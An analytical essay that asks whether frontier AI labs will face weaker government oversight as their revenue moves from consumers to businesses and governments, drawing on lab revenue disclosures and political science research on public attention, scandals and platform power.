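# Will frontier AI labs face weaker oversight as they sell more to businesses and governments?

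## The argument, and who now pays the frontier labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs earn money mainly by selling people and organizations monthly subscriptions to apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and by charging customers by use when they connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). Businesses buy both, and now supply about half of OpenAI's revenue and a large majority of Anthropic's.

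One argument about AI policy is that politicians act on what voters notice, and voters notice the companies whose products they use. A lab that sells mainly to banks, software firms and ministries can therefore expect less government scrutiny than one that sells to the general public. If that is right, government oversight of the most capable AI systems will weaken just as companies and public agencies use those systems more.

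### Scrutiny as a chain

Scrutiny, as the word is used from here on, means everything that runs from a worried public to an inspector at the door. It has four links:

- **Public attention:** how much people notice a company or an issue, and care about it, compared with other things. Political scientists call this salience.
- **Political agenda:** the matters on which legislators, ministers and agency heads actually spend their time.
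- **Binding rules:** the statutes, regulations and license conditions that a company must obey.
- **Enforcement:** inspections, demands for information, fines and lawsuits.

Oversight is the official part of the chain, namely rules, inspection and enforcement by public bodies.

The links need separate names because a firm can lose one and keep another. Hardly anyone can name the company that built their office elevator, and few politicians campaign on elevators, but inspectors still check them under rules that earlier legislators wrote. A company can also get heavy news coverage for years while legislators hold hearings and pass nothing.

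Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, is a recent example of the enforcement link at work. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent the company an investigative demand in October 2026 for information about consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The demand does not establish wrongdoing. It also leaves open what would happen to a lab with no consumers, since consumer protection was one of the commission's subjects.

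### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The labs' revenue is moving from individual subscribers to businesses and governments.
2. A firm with fewer consumers draws less public attention.
3. Less public attention leads to weaker rules and weaker enforcement.
4. Nothing else fills the gap. Accidents, business customers, investors and government buyers do not supply the pressure that the public has stopped supplying.

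The conclusion depends on all four. Someone who accepts every revenue figure can still reject the conclusion, for instance because a dangerous technology may attract attention whoever buys it, or because a bank's lawyers may ask harder questions than its customers would.

The argument also concludes that oversight will be weaker than it would otherwise have been. It might still be correct if legislators passed a new AI law every year, provided they would have passed stricter ones with more voters watching. Counting laws therefore cannot refute it. Older industries that sold largely to businesses or governments give a better test, because their record is longer.

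The following sections test the argument's four premises, starting with the one about revenue, because the other three matter little if the labs' revenue is not shifting toward businesses and governments.

### OpenAI: from three-quarters consumer to half

In October 2024 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told Bloomberg that paying consumers brought in about 75% of the company's revenue. By the start of 2026 the consumer share had fallen to 60%. In April Denise Dresser, then chief revenue officer, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) that enterprise made up more than 40% of revenue and that she expected it to match the consumer share by the end of the year. On 14 August 2026 Friar told shareholders that the enterprise business had already overtaken the consumer one, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. TNW relied on a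 person who attended the meeting, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later gave the same account in public. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported from a Wall Street Journal conference that business customers passed 50% of revenue in the third quarter, on sales of roughly $10 billion.

So OpenAI's consumer share fell by at least 25 percentage points in under two years, but its consumer business did not shrink. Friar put the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $40 billion in August, about double the figure a year before. If consumers supplied between 60% and 75% of the earlier $20 billion, the range between the two known splits, their annual spending rate rose from $12–15 billion in mid-2025 to nearly $20 billion a year later, an increase of roughly a third to two-thirds. In July, total revenue rose 20% and business revenue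 32%, so if consumer and business revenue were about equal in June, consumer revenue grew by about 8% that month.

A falling consumer share of revenue would reduce public attention only if attention followed that share, but the public experiences the product rather than the company's accounts. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April, by Dresser's count, and more than a billion by August, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that tracks technology companies. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep these users, because they help it sell to businesses. Dresser told business customers that their employees already know how to use ChatGPT, which makes it easier to introduce at work.

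### Anthropic: a business supplier with 40 million small customers

The numbers for Anthropic are far better because it has sold shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. After several amendments, it priced the shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Securities disclosure is a form of scrutiny, and most of what follows would be guesswork without it.

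Anthropic is growing so fast that any figure more than a few months old is a poor guide. Its revenue grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and then about twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). The amendment of 2 November added the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

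Anthropic divides this money into usage fees and subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports, usage fees came to $26.3 billion, or 79%, and subscriptions to $6.9 billion, or 21%. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts usage fees for the first half at about 80%, or $13.1 billion. That leaves about $13.2 billion in usage fees for the third quarter, or 78% of that quarter's revenue. These figures are coarsely rounded, but they give no sign that Anthropic was moving further toward usage fees during 2026. If anything, subscriptions' share rose slightly. On this evidence, the premise fits OpenAI, which is moving toward the revenue mix Anthropic already had.

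Dividing revenue by size of customer also shows who has influence over the company. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 each, which is close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month.

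The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. None of them passed 10%. The top five's share seems to be falling. It was 21% in the third quarter, compared with about 29% in the first half if the same five firms led all year.

Many of these customers' contracts also let them cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had just earned in a single quarter. Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. Today's revenue mix is recent and the market is changing quickly, so it is a poor basis for predicting the mix in 2030.

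Anthropic has a smaller public than OpenAI, but it does not seem to be trying to drop out of public view. When the company filed its draft IPO papers in June, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the market research firm Emarketer, said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". That is a fair judgment when Claude is compared with ChatGPT, which has a billion weekly users. Still, Anthropic has 40 million paying customers, made up of individuals and small firms, and it bought advertising during the 2026 Super Bowl to promise them that Claude would stay free of ads.

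Google publishes no comparable figures on who pays for its AI. Its parent, Alphabet, reports revenue for Google Cloud, but that segment also sells storage, computing power and office software. Google also builds its Gemini models into Search and Android, where people don't pay for them directly. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, so Google's reach looks similar to OpenAI's.

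### Why the shares do not line up

The published splits look alike and measure different things.

| Lab and period | Business side | Other side | What the split separates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | about 25% | about 75% | Paying consumers from everything else | Friar, to Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | 40% | 60% | Enterprise from consumer | TNW |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | over 50% | under 50% | Business customers from the rest | Blake |
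| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 79% | 21% | Usage fees from subscriptions | Sacra |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | 74% | 26% | Customers above $100,000 from smaller ones | Sacra |

The first difficulty is how labs account for cloud sales. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic, and the cloud company may keep part of the price. If a business pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a lab that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while a lab that books it net records $80 of revenue. Businesses make most of these purchases, so the choice affects the share of revenue that comes from business as well as the total. If the lab also had $100 of consumer revenue, business would account for half its revenue on a gross basis and 44% on a net basis.

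Run rates can depend heavily on accounting choices and on the period measured. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cut its stated run rate from about $70 billion to $50 billion, a difference equal to its entire run rate in mid-2025. Blake attributes part of the revision to a different accounting treatment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives $68 billion, while Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion for the end of October. Both numbers can be right, because revenue was still climbing.

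Not all subscriptions are personal. Anthropic sells Team seats at $20 to $125 per user per month, depending on seat type and billing, and its Enterprise plan charges for both seats and usage. An insurance company's payments for its claims department may therefore count partly as subscription revenue, alongside those of students and hobbyists. Usage fees can also come from individuals, who can pay for usage beyond their plan's limits. An analyst noted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kahn calls those who pay usage fees "enterprise customers", which is mostly true, but Anthropic's own breakdown is by type of fee, not type of customer.

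The split by customer size gives a firmer limit. Nearly every individual spends less than $100,000 a year on Claude, so nearly all individuals are among the 40 million small customers who supply 26% of revenue. A few may spend more, since the 11,900 large customers include "prosumers", people who buy for professional use (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Organizations must still supply at least close to three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and probably more, because many of the small customers are small businesses. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow the same check.

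The last difficulty, which bears most directly on public attention, is that some of the labs' business customers serve consumers themselves. Dresser lists Uber, DoorDash and Nextdoor among OpenAI's customers but doesn't distinguish what their staff use internally from what their own users see. When a company builds a model into an app, its payments to the lab count as business revenue, and the app's users may never learn which lab's model they are using. Revenue tables don't separate this use from a model that sorts invoices in a back office. The difference matters a great deal to the argument because millions of people depend on the lab through the app and could be hurt by its mistakes, but they would probably complain to the company whose name is on the screen.

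Advertising reverses the pattern. OpenAI's advertising business was approaching a $1 billion run rate in August, six months after the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers are businesses, but they pay to reach a mass audience. If advertising grows, OpenAI could earn more from companies while depending more on the public.

### How much governments pay

The premise speaks of businesses *and governments*, and none of these splits separates governments out. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several frontier labs. Against OpenAI's run rate of $40 billion in August 2026, one such agreement comes to

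$200 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.5%.

The $200 million contract equals 0.25% of Sacra's $80 billion estimate of Anthropic's revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earned that much in about 26 hours. These comparisons overstate the contract's importance, because $200 million is the most the government may spend, not a yearly payment.

Anthropic's multi-year partnership with Snowflake, a data software company, is the same size as the Pentagon ceiling. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. It might have to cut off these customers, who brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, roughly ten times the Pentagon ceiling.

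A single contract is only part of government demand. Civilian agencies, states, cities and foreign governments also buy AI, some of them through contractors or cloud platforms, so the lab's accounts may record the customer as private. But total government spending would have to be very large to matter financially. To supply even 5% of an $80 billion run rate, governments would have to spend $4 billion a year, equal to twenty such contracts used in full every year.

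A $200 million government contract mattered more when the labs were small. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so a contract with that ceiling could have been worth more than half of its annual revenue. A lab in that position might well change its conduct to keep a government customer. Two years later, the same contract would be a very small share of Anthropic's revenue, so fear of losing the money can no longer be a strong reason for a lab to please an agency, or for investors to worry about one.

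If selling to governments affects oversight, it probably does so through political influence. An agency that has built a lab's model into its daily work has a reason to protect the lab, and may find it awkward when another part of the same government proposes to fine or restrict it. Political scientists call this structural power, meaning influence that a firm has because the government depends on it, without having to lobby. A government buyer can also strengthen oversight by demanding tests and access that no ordinary customer would get. Neither effect depends much on the size of the contract. A ministry with a $200 million contract may depend on the lab far more than the lab depends on the ministry.

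## How public attention limits business influence over rules

The third premise, that rules and enforcement weaken when the public stops paying attention, has more research behind it than the other three, though almost none of that research is about AI. Much of it starts from the rules for buying a company against its managers' wishes, a subject few voters have ever thought about.

### Takeover rules in four countries

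A takeover is hostile when the buyer bypasses the managers and makes its offer to the shareholders. Managers often lose their jobs afterwards, so they care a great deal about the rules. Some countries make hostile bids easy, and others let companies defend themselves. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, compared France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to find out why their rules differed. According to *Quiet politics*, a detailed summary of the resulting book, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. The rules differed because managers in different countries wanted different things, not because of party politics or coalitions of interest groups.

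Culpepper argues that voters can follow only a few issues at a time and that takeover law is rarely one of them, so a party gains little by fighting over it. Ministers and legislators are left with a technical subject, no instructions from voters and a need for advice. Managers can supply that advice through lobbyists who know the subject in detail, and legislators defer to managers because they know how companies run. Journalists also defer to managers because they value businesspeople's expertise and quotable lines, as Culpepper (2021) points out in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, so managers shape what little coverage there is. Governments often ask managers to sit on the committee that drafts the rules. Culpepper sees these advantages, rather than campaign donations, as the real source of managers' influence.

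For example, in 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange. Unions had no seat. Dutch companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper disagrees, because the managers most wanted to keep their defenses against hostile takeovers, and they did.

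Business influence over rules depends on few people paying attention. Once an issue draws public attention, legislators can win votes by taking it up, business reporters have a reason to learn the technical details, and an expert's word is no longer enough to settle it. Culpepper (2010) found in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

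Executive pay is the book's contrasting case, because it concerns the same managers but anyone can have an opinion about a salary. In Switzerland, the collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 revealed how much managers earned even when they failed. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013 (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

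These comparisons don't prove that public attention limits business influence, because nobody assigned attention to issues at random, and executive pay differs from takeover law in more ways than being better known. Business also wins some highly publicized fights. German banks campaigned publicly and successfully for looser EU rules on how much capital they must hold. According to Morgan and Ibsen, the banks persuaded other companies and unions that strict rules would cut lending to small firms. Swiss business defeated an inheritance tax with similar warnings about lost investment. British companies tried this approach against Brexit and failed.

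AI companies might copy the German banks, which won by recruiting their business customers. A lab whose models are used by thousands of companies could similarly get hospitals and small manufacturers to tell legislators that a strict rule would raise their costs. This would resemble platform power, the protection a company gets from having many consumers who rely on it, but with businesses in place of consumers.

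### Formal and informal rules

The second dimension of Culpepper's scheme, after salience, is how formal the rules are. Formal rules come from legislatures and regulators, and informal ones from private agreements and codes. *From Quiet to Noisy Politics* (Mach, David and colleagues, 2021) applies the scheme to Switzerland. Business influence is strongest where few people care and the rules are informal, because companies then write the rules themselves, and weakest where many people care and parliament or a referendum decides.

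An example makes the grid easier to use. Suppose an insurance company pays a frontier lab for API access and uses the model to sort claims, paying some and refusing others. Claimants never see the lab's name. Rules for this product could come about in any of four settings:

| | Informal rules | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few people care | Labs and insurers agree among themselves how to test claims models | An insurance regulator writes record-keeping rules after consulting the industry |
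| Many people care | Labs publish a joint pledge after press reports of wrongful refusals | Legislators debate a bill on automated refusals before an election |

The product starts in the top left. It would move down if enough people heard about wrongful refusals, and right if an official body took up the matter.

Companies can also try to keep an issue out of public view. Swiss boards long used special classes of shares to keep foreign buyers out. A 1957 supreme court ruling put this practice at risk, and the companies feared a public debate about it. In 1961 the bankers' association and most of the largest firms that used such shares settled the matter privately in what they called a Gentlemen's Agreement. In 1963 the director of the main business federation said, "Our influence in Bern is larger when we stay discreetly in the background." A voluntary AI safety standard could similarly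 remove legislators' reason to ask about AI products, though it may also make those products safer.

### Who pays, who gains and who complains

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted regulation by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. He doubted the economists' theory of "capture", in which industries come to control their regulators, and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' note on the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation*. The established examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching handout. The last column adds policies that might affect the insurer's claims model.

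| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name | Established example | Example for the claims model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | A law that splits the cost of wrongful refusals between lab and insurer |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | A duty on labs to test models and show inspectors the results |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbors | A public subsidy for the lab's data centers |
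| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | A tax-funded service that helps anyone challenge an automated decision |

Public attention matters most in the second row, where a few labs would pay for the testing and know how much it cost them. The benefit would reach millions of people in small amounts, and most of them would never learn that a test had spared them an error. Rules like this usually need someone, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, to rouse public support, which is why Wilson called the politics entrepreneurial. Most proposals for AI safety rules distribute costs and benefits this way. Disputes over liability depend much less on public attention, because labs and insurers can both afford good lawyers.

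*Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (Gormley, 1986) classifies issues by both salience and complexity. Complex, obscure issues produce board-room politics, in which companies and specialist officials settle things between them. Complex, salient issues produce operating-room politics, in which experts still do the work but politicians and the public watch. The claims model is an example of the first kind, and a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous medical advice is an example of the second. Public attention does not make the technology simpler, so even after a scandal, much of the drafting would fall to people who understand the models, many of whom work for the labs.

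Someone also has to check that rules are enforced. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In a fire-alarm system, Congress gives citizens and organized groups ways to complain and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because they take less time and let legislators claim credit for solving problems that people actually have.

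The same distinction applies to agencies that oversee companies, and it shows a weakness in the oversight of business AI. If an insurer using a lab's model wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant has a reason to complain but doesn't know that a model was involved. The insurer knows, but complaining would expose its own refusals. The lab may not know what the insurer does with the model's output. A consumer chatbot's user, by contrast, sees the mistake and the company's name on one screen. If labs shift their sales from consumers to businesses, they could therefore lose the complaints that act as fire alarms for harm to third parties (people who are neither seller nor buyer), even if the public cared about AI as much as ever.

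Police patrols, like elevator inspections, do not depend on anyone complaining. But a legislature first has to create and fund an inspectorate, which is easiest while the public is paying attention.

### What a scandal does to opinion

Quiet issues sometimes become loud because of a focusing event, a sudden crisis, accident or scandal that puts an issue on the public and political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's widely used definition requires that the harm fall on a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026) drops both conditions. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler point out there that the 2008 financial crisis was a focusing event even though Goldman Sachs knew that the market was falling well before the public did. The wider definition suits business AI better, since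 a lab and its customer would probably know about a serious failure before anyone else.

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news about bank scandals changes what voters want in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In early 2020 they asked 27,673 people about their backgrounds and opinions. About 17,500 took part in a second wave, in which each person read one news-style article and then answered six questions about bank regulation, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the eight articles described a real scandal at a large bank, and the control article described ordinary business at a company such as Office Depot.

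All five scandal articles increased support for regulation, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points, which is 13–17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) or about 3% of the length of the scale. The increase did not differ significantly between versions of the story, some of which added a politician's comments, a victim's experience or an account of the banks' close ties to regulators. Taeku Lee had expected the victims' stories to work best (interview in Grossmann 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*).

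In the autumn the researchers repeated the test with different banks, using only the article about ties to regulators. The effect fell to 0.06 points. The results by country were uneven:

| Country | Bank, spring 2020 | Significant rise? | Bank, autumn 2020 | Significant rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Westpac | Yes | Commonwealth Bank | Yes |
| France | Société Générale | Yes | BNP Paribas | Yes |
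| Germany | Deutsche Bank | Yes | Wirecard | No |
| Switzerland | UBS | No | Raiffeisen | No |
| United Kingdom | Lloyds | No | RBS | Yes |
| United States | Wells Fargo | Yes | Goldman Sachs | No |

The study was not designed to compare consumer companies with business suppliers, but its autumn results hint at a difference. Articles about Wirecard, which processed payments for merchants, and Goldman Sachs, which served mainly companies and investors, did not move opinion significantly. This fits the argument about AI labs, but the article on Raiffeisen, a retail bank, had no significant effect either. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the German result to features of the Wirecard article and the American result to the heated election campaign.

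The 2026 study found larger effects with a technology company. In March 2023, Culpepper and colleagues ran a two-part survey that 3,986 people completed in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten days after the first questionnaire, they invited participants back to read one of two articles. One described the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy gained access to private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other described a retailer.

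The scandal article increased support for technology regulation in all four countries, with gains ranging from 0.10 points in the United Kingdom to 0.32 in the United States on a five-point scale. It had a larger effect on how much the issue mattered to people personally, which rose by 0.44 points across the four countries and by 0.55 in the United States. Anger rose by 1.58 points and statistically accounted for nearly all of the other effects. People on the left and right reacted about equally. The share of readers who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% before the article to 50% after it among centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% among progressives.

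Passing a law takes much more than the survey answers these studies collected. Both measured opinion after people had read an article the researchers gave them, which many would never have opened otherwise. Readers of the Cambridge Analytica article also said they were more likely to sign a petition, protest or contact a politician, but the increase was not significant in France and the United Kingdom, and people can say this without acting on it. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone may have angered readers.

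The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI labs, because Facebook is one of the best-known consumer companies in the world and its own users were the victims. It does not show how people would react to a scandal at a supplier they had never heard of.

### From anger to law

The best evidence on this comes from Goldman Sachs in 2010. In April, Senate Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank bill, the main American response to the financial crisis. The crisis alone had not created enough pressure to pass it. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator who chaired an investigations subcommittee, had subpoenaed the bank's emails. Goldman handed over about two million, apparently expecting nobody to read them all, but Levin's staff went through them. On 27 April, Levin questioned the bank's executives for 11 hours about messages in which employees crudely disparaged products the bank was selling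 to its clients.

Republican opposition collapsed within days, and the bill became law within three months, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*. Culpepper told Grossmann that the Republicans still disliked the bill but did not want to support Goldman Sachs on television.

Goldman Sachs drew public anger even though most of its clients were institutions, which weakens the simple argument that AI labs will escape public attention by selling to businesses and governments. But the Senate hearing on Goldman followed a financial crisis that had hurt millions of people, and it depended on a senator with the power to demand documents. A pattern of wrongful decisions by one insurer's claims software would initially affect far fewer people, and a senator would be less likely to investigate it.

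Public attention also does more to limit business influence when a bill is ready. On 2 June 2013 the EU's draft data protection regulation, the GDPR, was in trouble, with more than 3,000 amendments, most from outside the EU. Four days later newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and technology companies' part in it. The following March the European Parliament passed the draft with only ten votes against. In the United States the same leaks produced no general privacy law. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and by the time it did, close consultation with the technology companies had weakened the text so much that privacy advocates disliked it too.

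Rules passed after a scandal tend to weaken once people lose interest. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. California's legislators passed a privacy law in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was about to put a stricter one to a popular vote. When companies began to weaken the law, Mactaggart put a second measure on the ballot in 2020, written so that later amendments could only strengthen it. It won about 56% of the vote. The companies then promoted milder laws in other states, and Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote Virginia's.

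Polarization can stop a scandal from changing people's minds. Culpepper and Lee separate hard issues, which voters have to work through, from easy ones, where they already know what their side thinks. In every country in the bank study, at least 40% of people said they understood financial issues slightly well at best, which left room for news to change their minds. American climate policy is an easy issue in this sense. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's own scientists had modeled global warming accurately in the late 1970s, but the company had kept stressing doubt in public. In a later survey experiment, British, French and German readers of this story wanted more climate regulation, as did American Democrats, but American Republicans did not.

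The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is more worrying for AI, because opinion split by party even though more than 70% of Americans in the researchers' surveys said they knew little about cryptocurrency. The founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent Democratic donor, and partisan media told two different stories. Prospect reports that 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The figure was 42% among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12% among Republicans who relied on right-wing media. If voters come to associate particular AI labs with one party, a scandal at one of them could divide opinion in the same way.

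Prospect also objects that the book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old. That is a little unfair to the California example, whose laws date from 2018 and 2020, but the concern is serious. Dave Karpf, a media scholar, adds that scandals need an independent press to publicize them, and that billionaires now own several of the outlets that once did. Culpepper argued in 2021 that the media can correct an imbalance of power only when people get the same news.

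### Publicity and compliance

The third premise covers enforcement as well as rules, and for enforcement researchers have measured what companies do, which is better evidence than opinions. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines passed a certain threshold. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, which differed in little except the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release.

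Many of the workplaces that OSHA inspects are factories and building sites, which sell little to the public. Their managers still cared about a critical press release, perhaps because workers, business customers and neighbors would read it. So publicity can also discipline companies that sell mainly to other businesses, if an inspector has found something to publicize.

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that offenses grew more in severity than in number. The study counts only violations that agencies caught, so the true increase may be larger. National and specialist reporters cover AI labs, so the loss of a small-town paper would not affect the labs in the same way.

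Public attention can push regulators to act faster rather than more strictly. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Daniel Carpenter, 2002) found that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated got more press coverage. Patients wanted the drugs, and officials felt pressure to approve them quickly. Public enthusiasm for an AI product could put similar pressure on its regulator.

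### The case for keeping AI policy quiet

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a prominent public debate would make AI rules worse. His *Seductive Salience* argues that most of AI's effects are hard to see, and that its benefits will arrive as slightly faster growth that nobody credits to AI, while job losses in a particular place will be obvious. Leicht expects that once AI becomes a leading political issue, politicians will attach it to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate greed, big technology companies or the cost of living, and that whether an AI bill passes will then depend on how voters feel about the economy.

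Leicht argues that AI policy becomes more volatile when AI politics attracts more public attention. This matters most where small errors in a rule can reverse its effect. Leicht gives the example of safety regulation for frontier models, where a heavy-handed rule could push labs to use their best models only internally, beyond democratic control. Leicht would rather see officials, companies and safety advocates work out such rules before the public becomes heavily involved.

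Leicht favors quiet policymaking only on some issues. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would never pass without public pressure. Public attention is also good at blocking proposals. A coalition ranging from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction defeated proposals for a moratorium on AI regulation without needing to agree on an alternative. Leicht answers the objection that delay is undemocratic by arguing that elected representatives may reasonably try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result.

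Some evidence suggests that low public attention can work against business. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, studied how Germany made producers responsible for single-use plastic waste. Specialist officials used their own expertise to push through a different design from the one companies wanted, even though business would be expected to dominate such an obscure subject. They could do this because their organization had a strong interest of its own in the outcome. To do the same, an AI regulator would need staff who understand the models and a reason to disagree with the labs. An agency that relies on a lab's products may lack that reason.

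The main reply to Leicht is that low public attention favors the best-organized groups. These are usually businesses, but in Denmark they have also included large unions, which made deals with employers that hurt some groups of workers. Some union members rebelled when they found out. In AI policy, the organized groups are the labs, cloud companies, large customers and well-funded advocacy groups. Leicht considers the advocates a real counterweight and rejects the comparison with the small charities that fought the tobacco industry. But the advocates focus on some risks more than others, and people whose insurance claims are wrongly refused have no obvious representative.

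Leicht's plan also depends on the threat of public attention. Leicht argues that companies should compromise now because, if they refuse, their opponents will turn to populist politicians and the companies will get much harsher rules later. That gives a lab a reason to bargain only if it believes voters could turn against it. If fewer voters deal with the labs directly, the threat becomes less believable, and the labs can offer less.

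## How loyal consumers can shield a company

Pepper Culpepper, who showed how managers win on issues that nobody follows, has also studied how popularity protects companies. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that politicians hesitate to regulate a service their voters rely on every day. If so, a lab that swaps consumers for business customers has less to fear from angry voters, but it also loses a defense and may become easier to regulate. This is the most serious theoretical objection to the third premise, because oversight might not weaken even if public attention falls.

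### Platform power

Culpepper and his co-author Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT, call this defense platform power. A company has this power when it operates on a large scale, though not necessarily as a monopoly, and deals directly with many consumers who have made its service part of their daily lives. A legislator considering a rule that would make the service slower or more expensive expects those consumers to be annoyed, and may drop the idea before any lobbyist calls. The effect is largely automatic because "it happens in the minds of politicians."

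Amazon's customers tend to take its side against the state because they both like the company and depend on it. Dependence alone doesn't win this support. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they worry that it will overcharge them and want the state to keep it in check. Affection alone may not be enough either, since people love Lego but could manage without it.

Unlike consumer loyalty, lobbying requires a company to spend money and persuade someone. Amazon raised its US lobbying budget from $2.5 million to about $13 million in the five years to 2017, but Culpepper and Thelen doubt that this money explains most of its influence. Structural power is more like consumer loyalty because it also works without effort from the company, but it depends on politicians' fear of losing investment and jobs. That fear applies less to Google, which employs relatively few people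 and is not expected to stop improving its search engine in response to regulation.

Most large firms prefer to influence politics quietly, but companies with platform power sometimes want a public fight because they expect to win it. When California moved to tax online sales after the 2008 financial crisis, Amazon put millions into a referendum campaign under the slogan "More Jobs Not Taxes." It called off the campaign when legislators agreed to delay the tax for a year.

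To shield a company, consumers must also be able to vote for the politicians who regulate it. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities where they ride, but Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, and mayors in several countries have regulated Airbnb more strictly. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Union, where many more of its guests are voters.

### Uber in two countries

In the United States, Uber presented its disputes with city governments as a fight against inefficient taxi monopolies. When a city proposed an unwelcome rule, the company often added a tab to its app that let riders send the city an objection. Consumers usually stay out of politics because each loses only a little from a rule, and few would write a letter about it. The tab let riders object by pushing a button, and it let Uber choose the wording. In 2020, Uber threatened to leave California unless voters passed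 Proposition 22, which would keep its drivers from gaining the rights of employees, as Good Authority noted in an interview with Thelen. Voters passed the measure that November.

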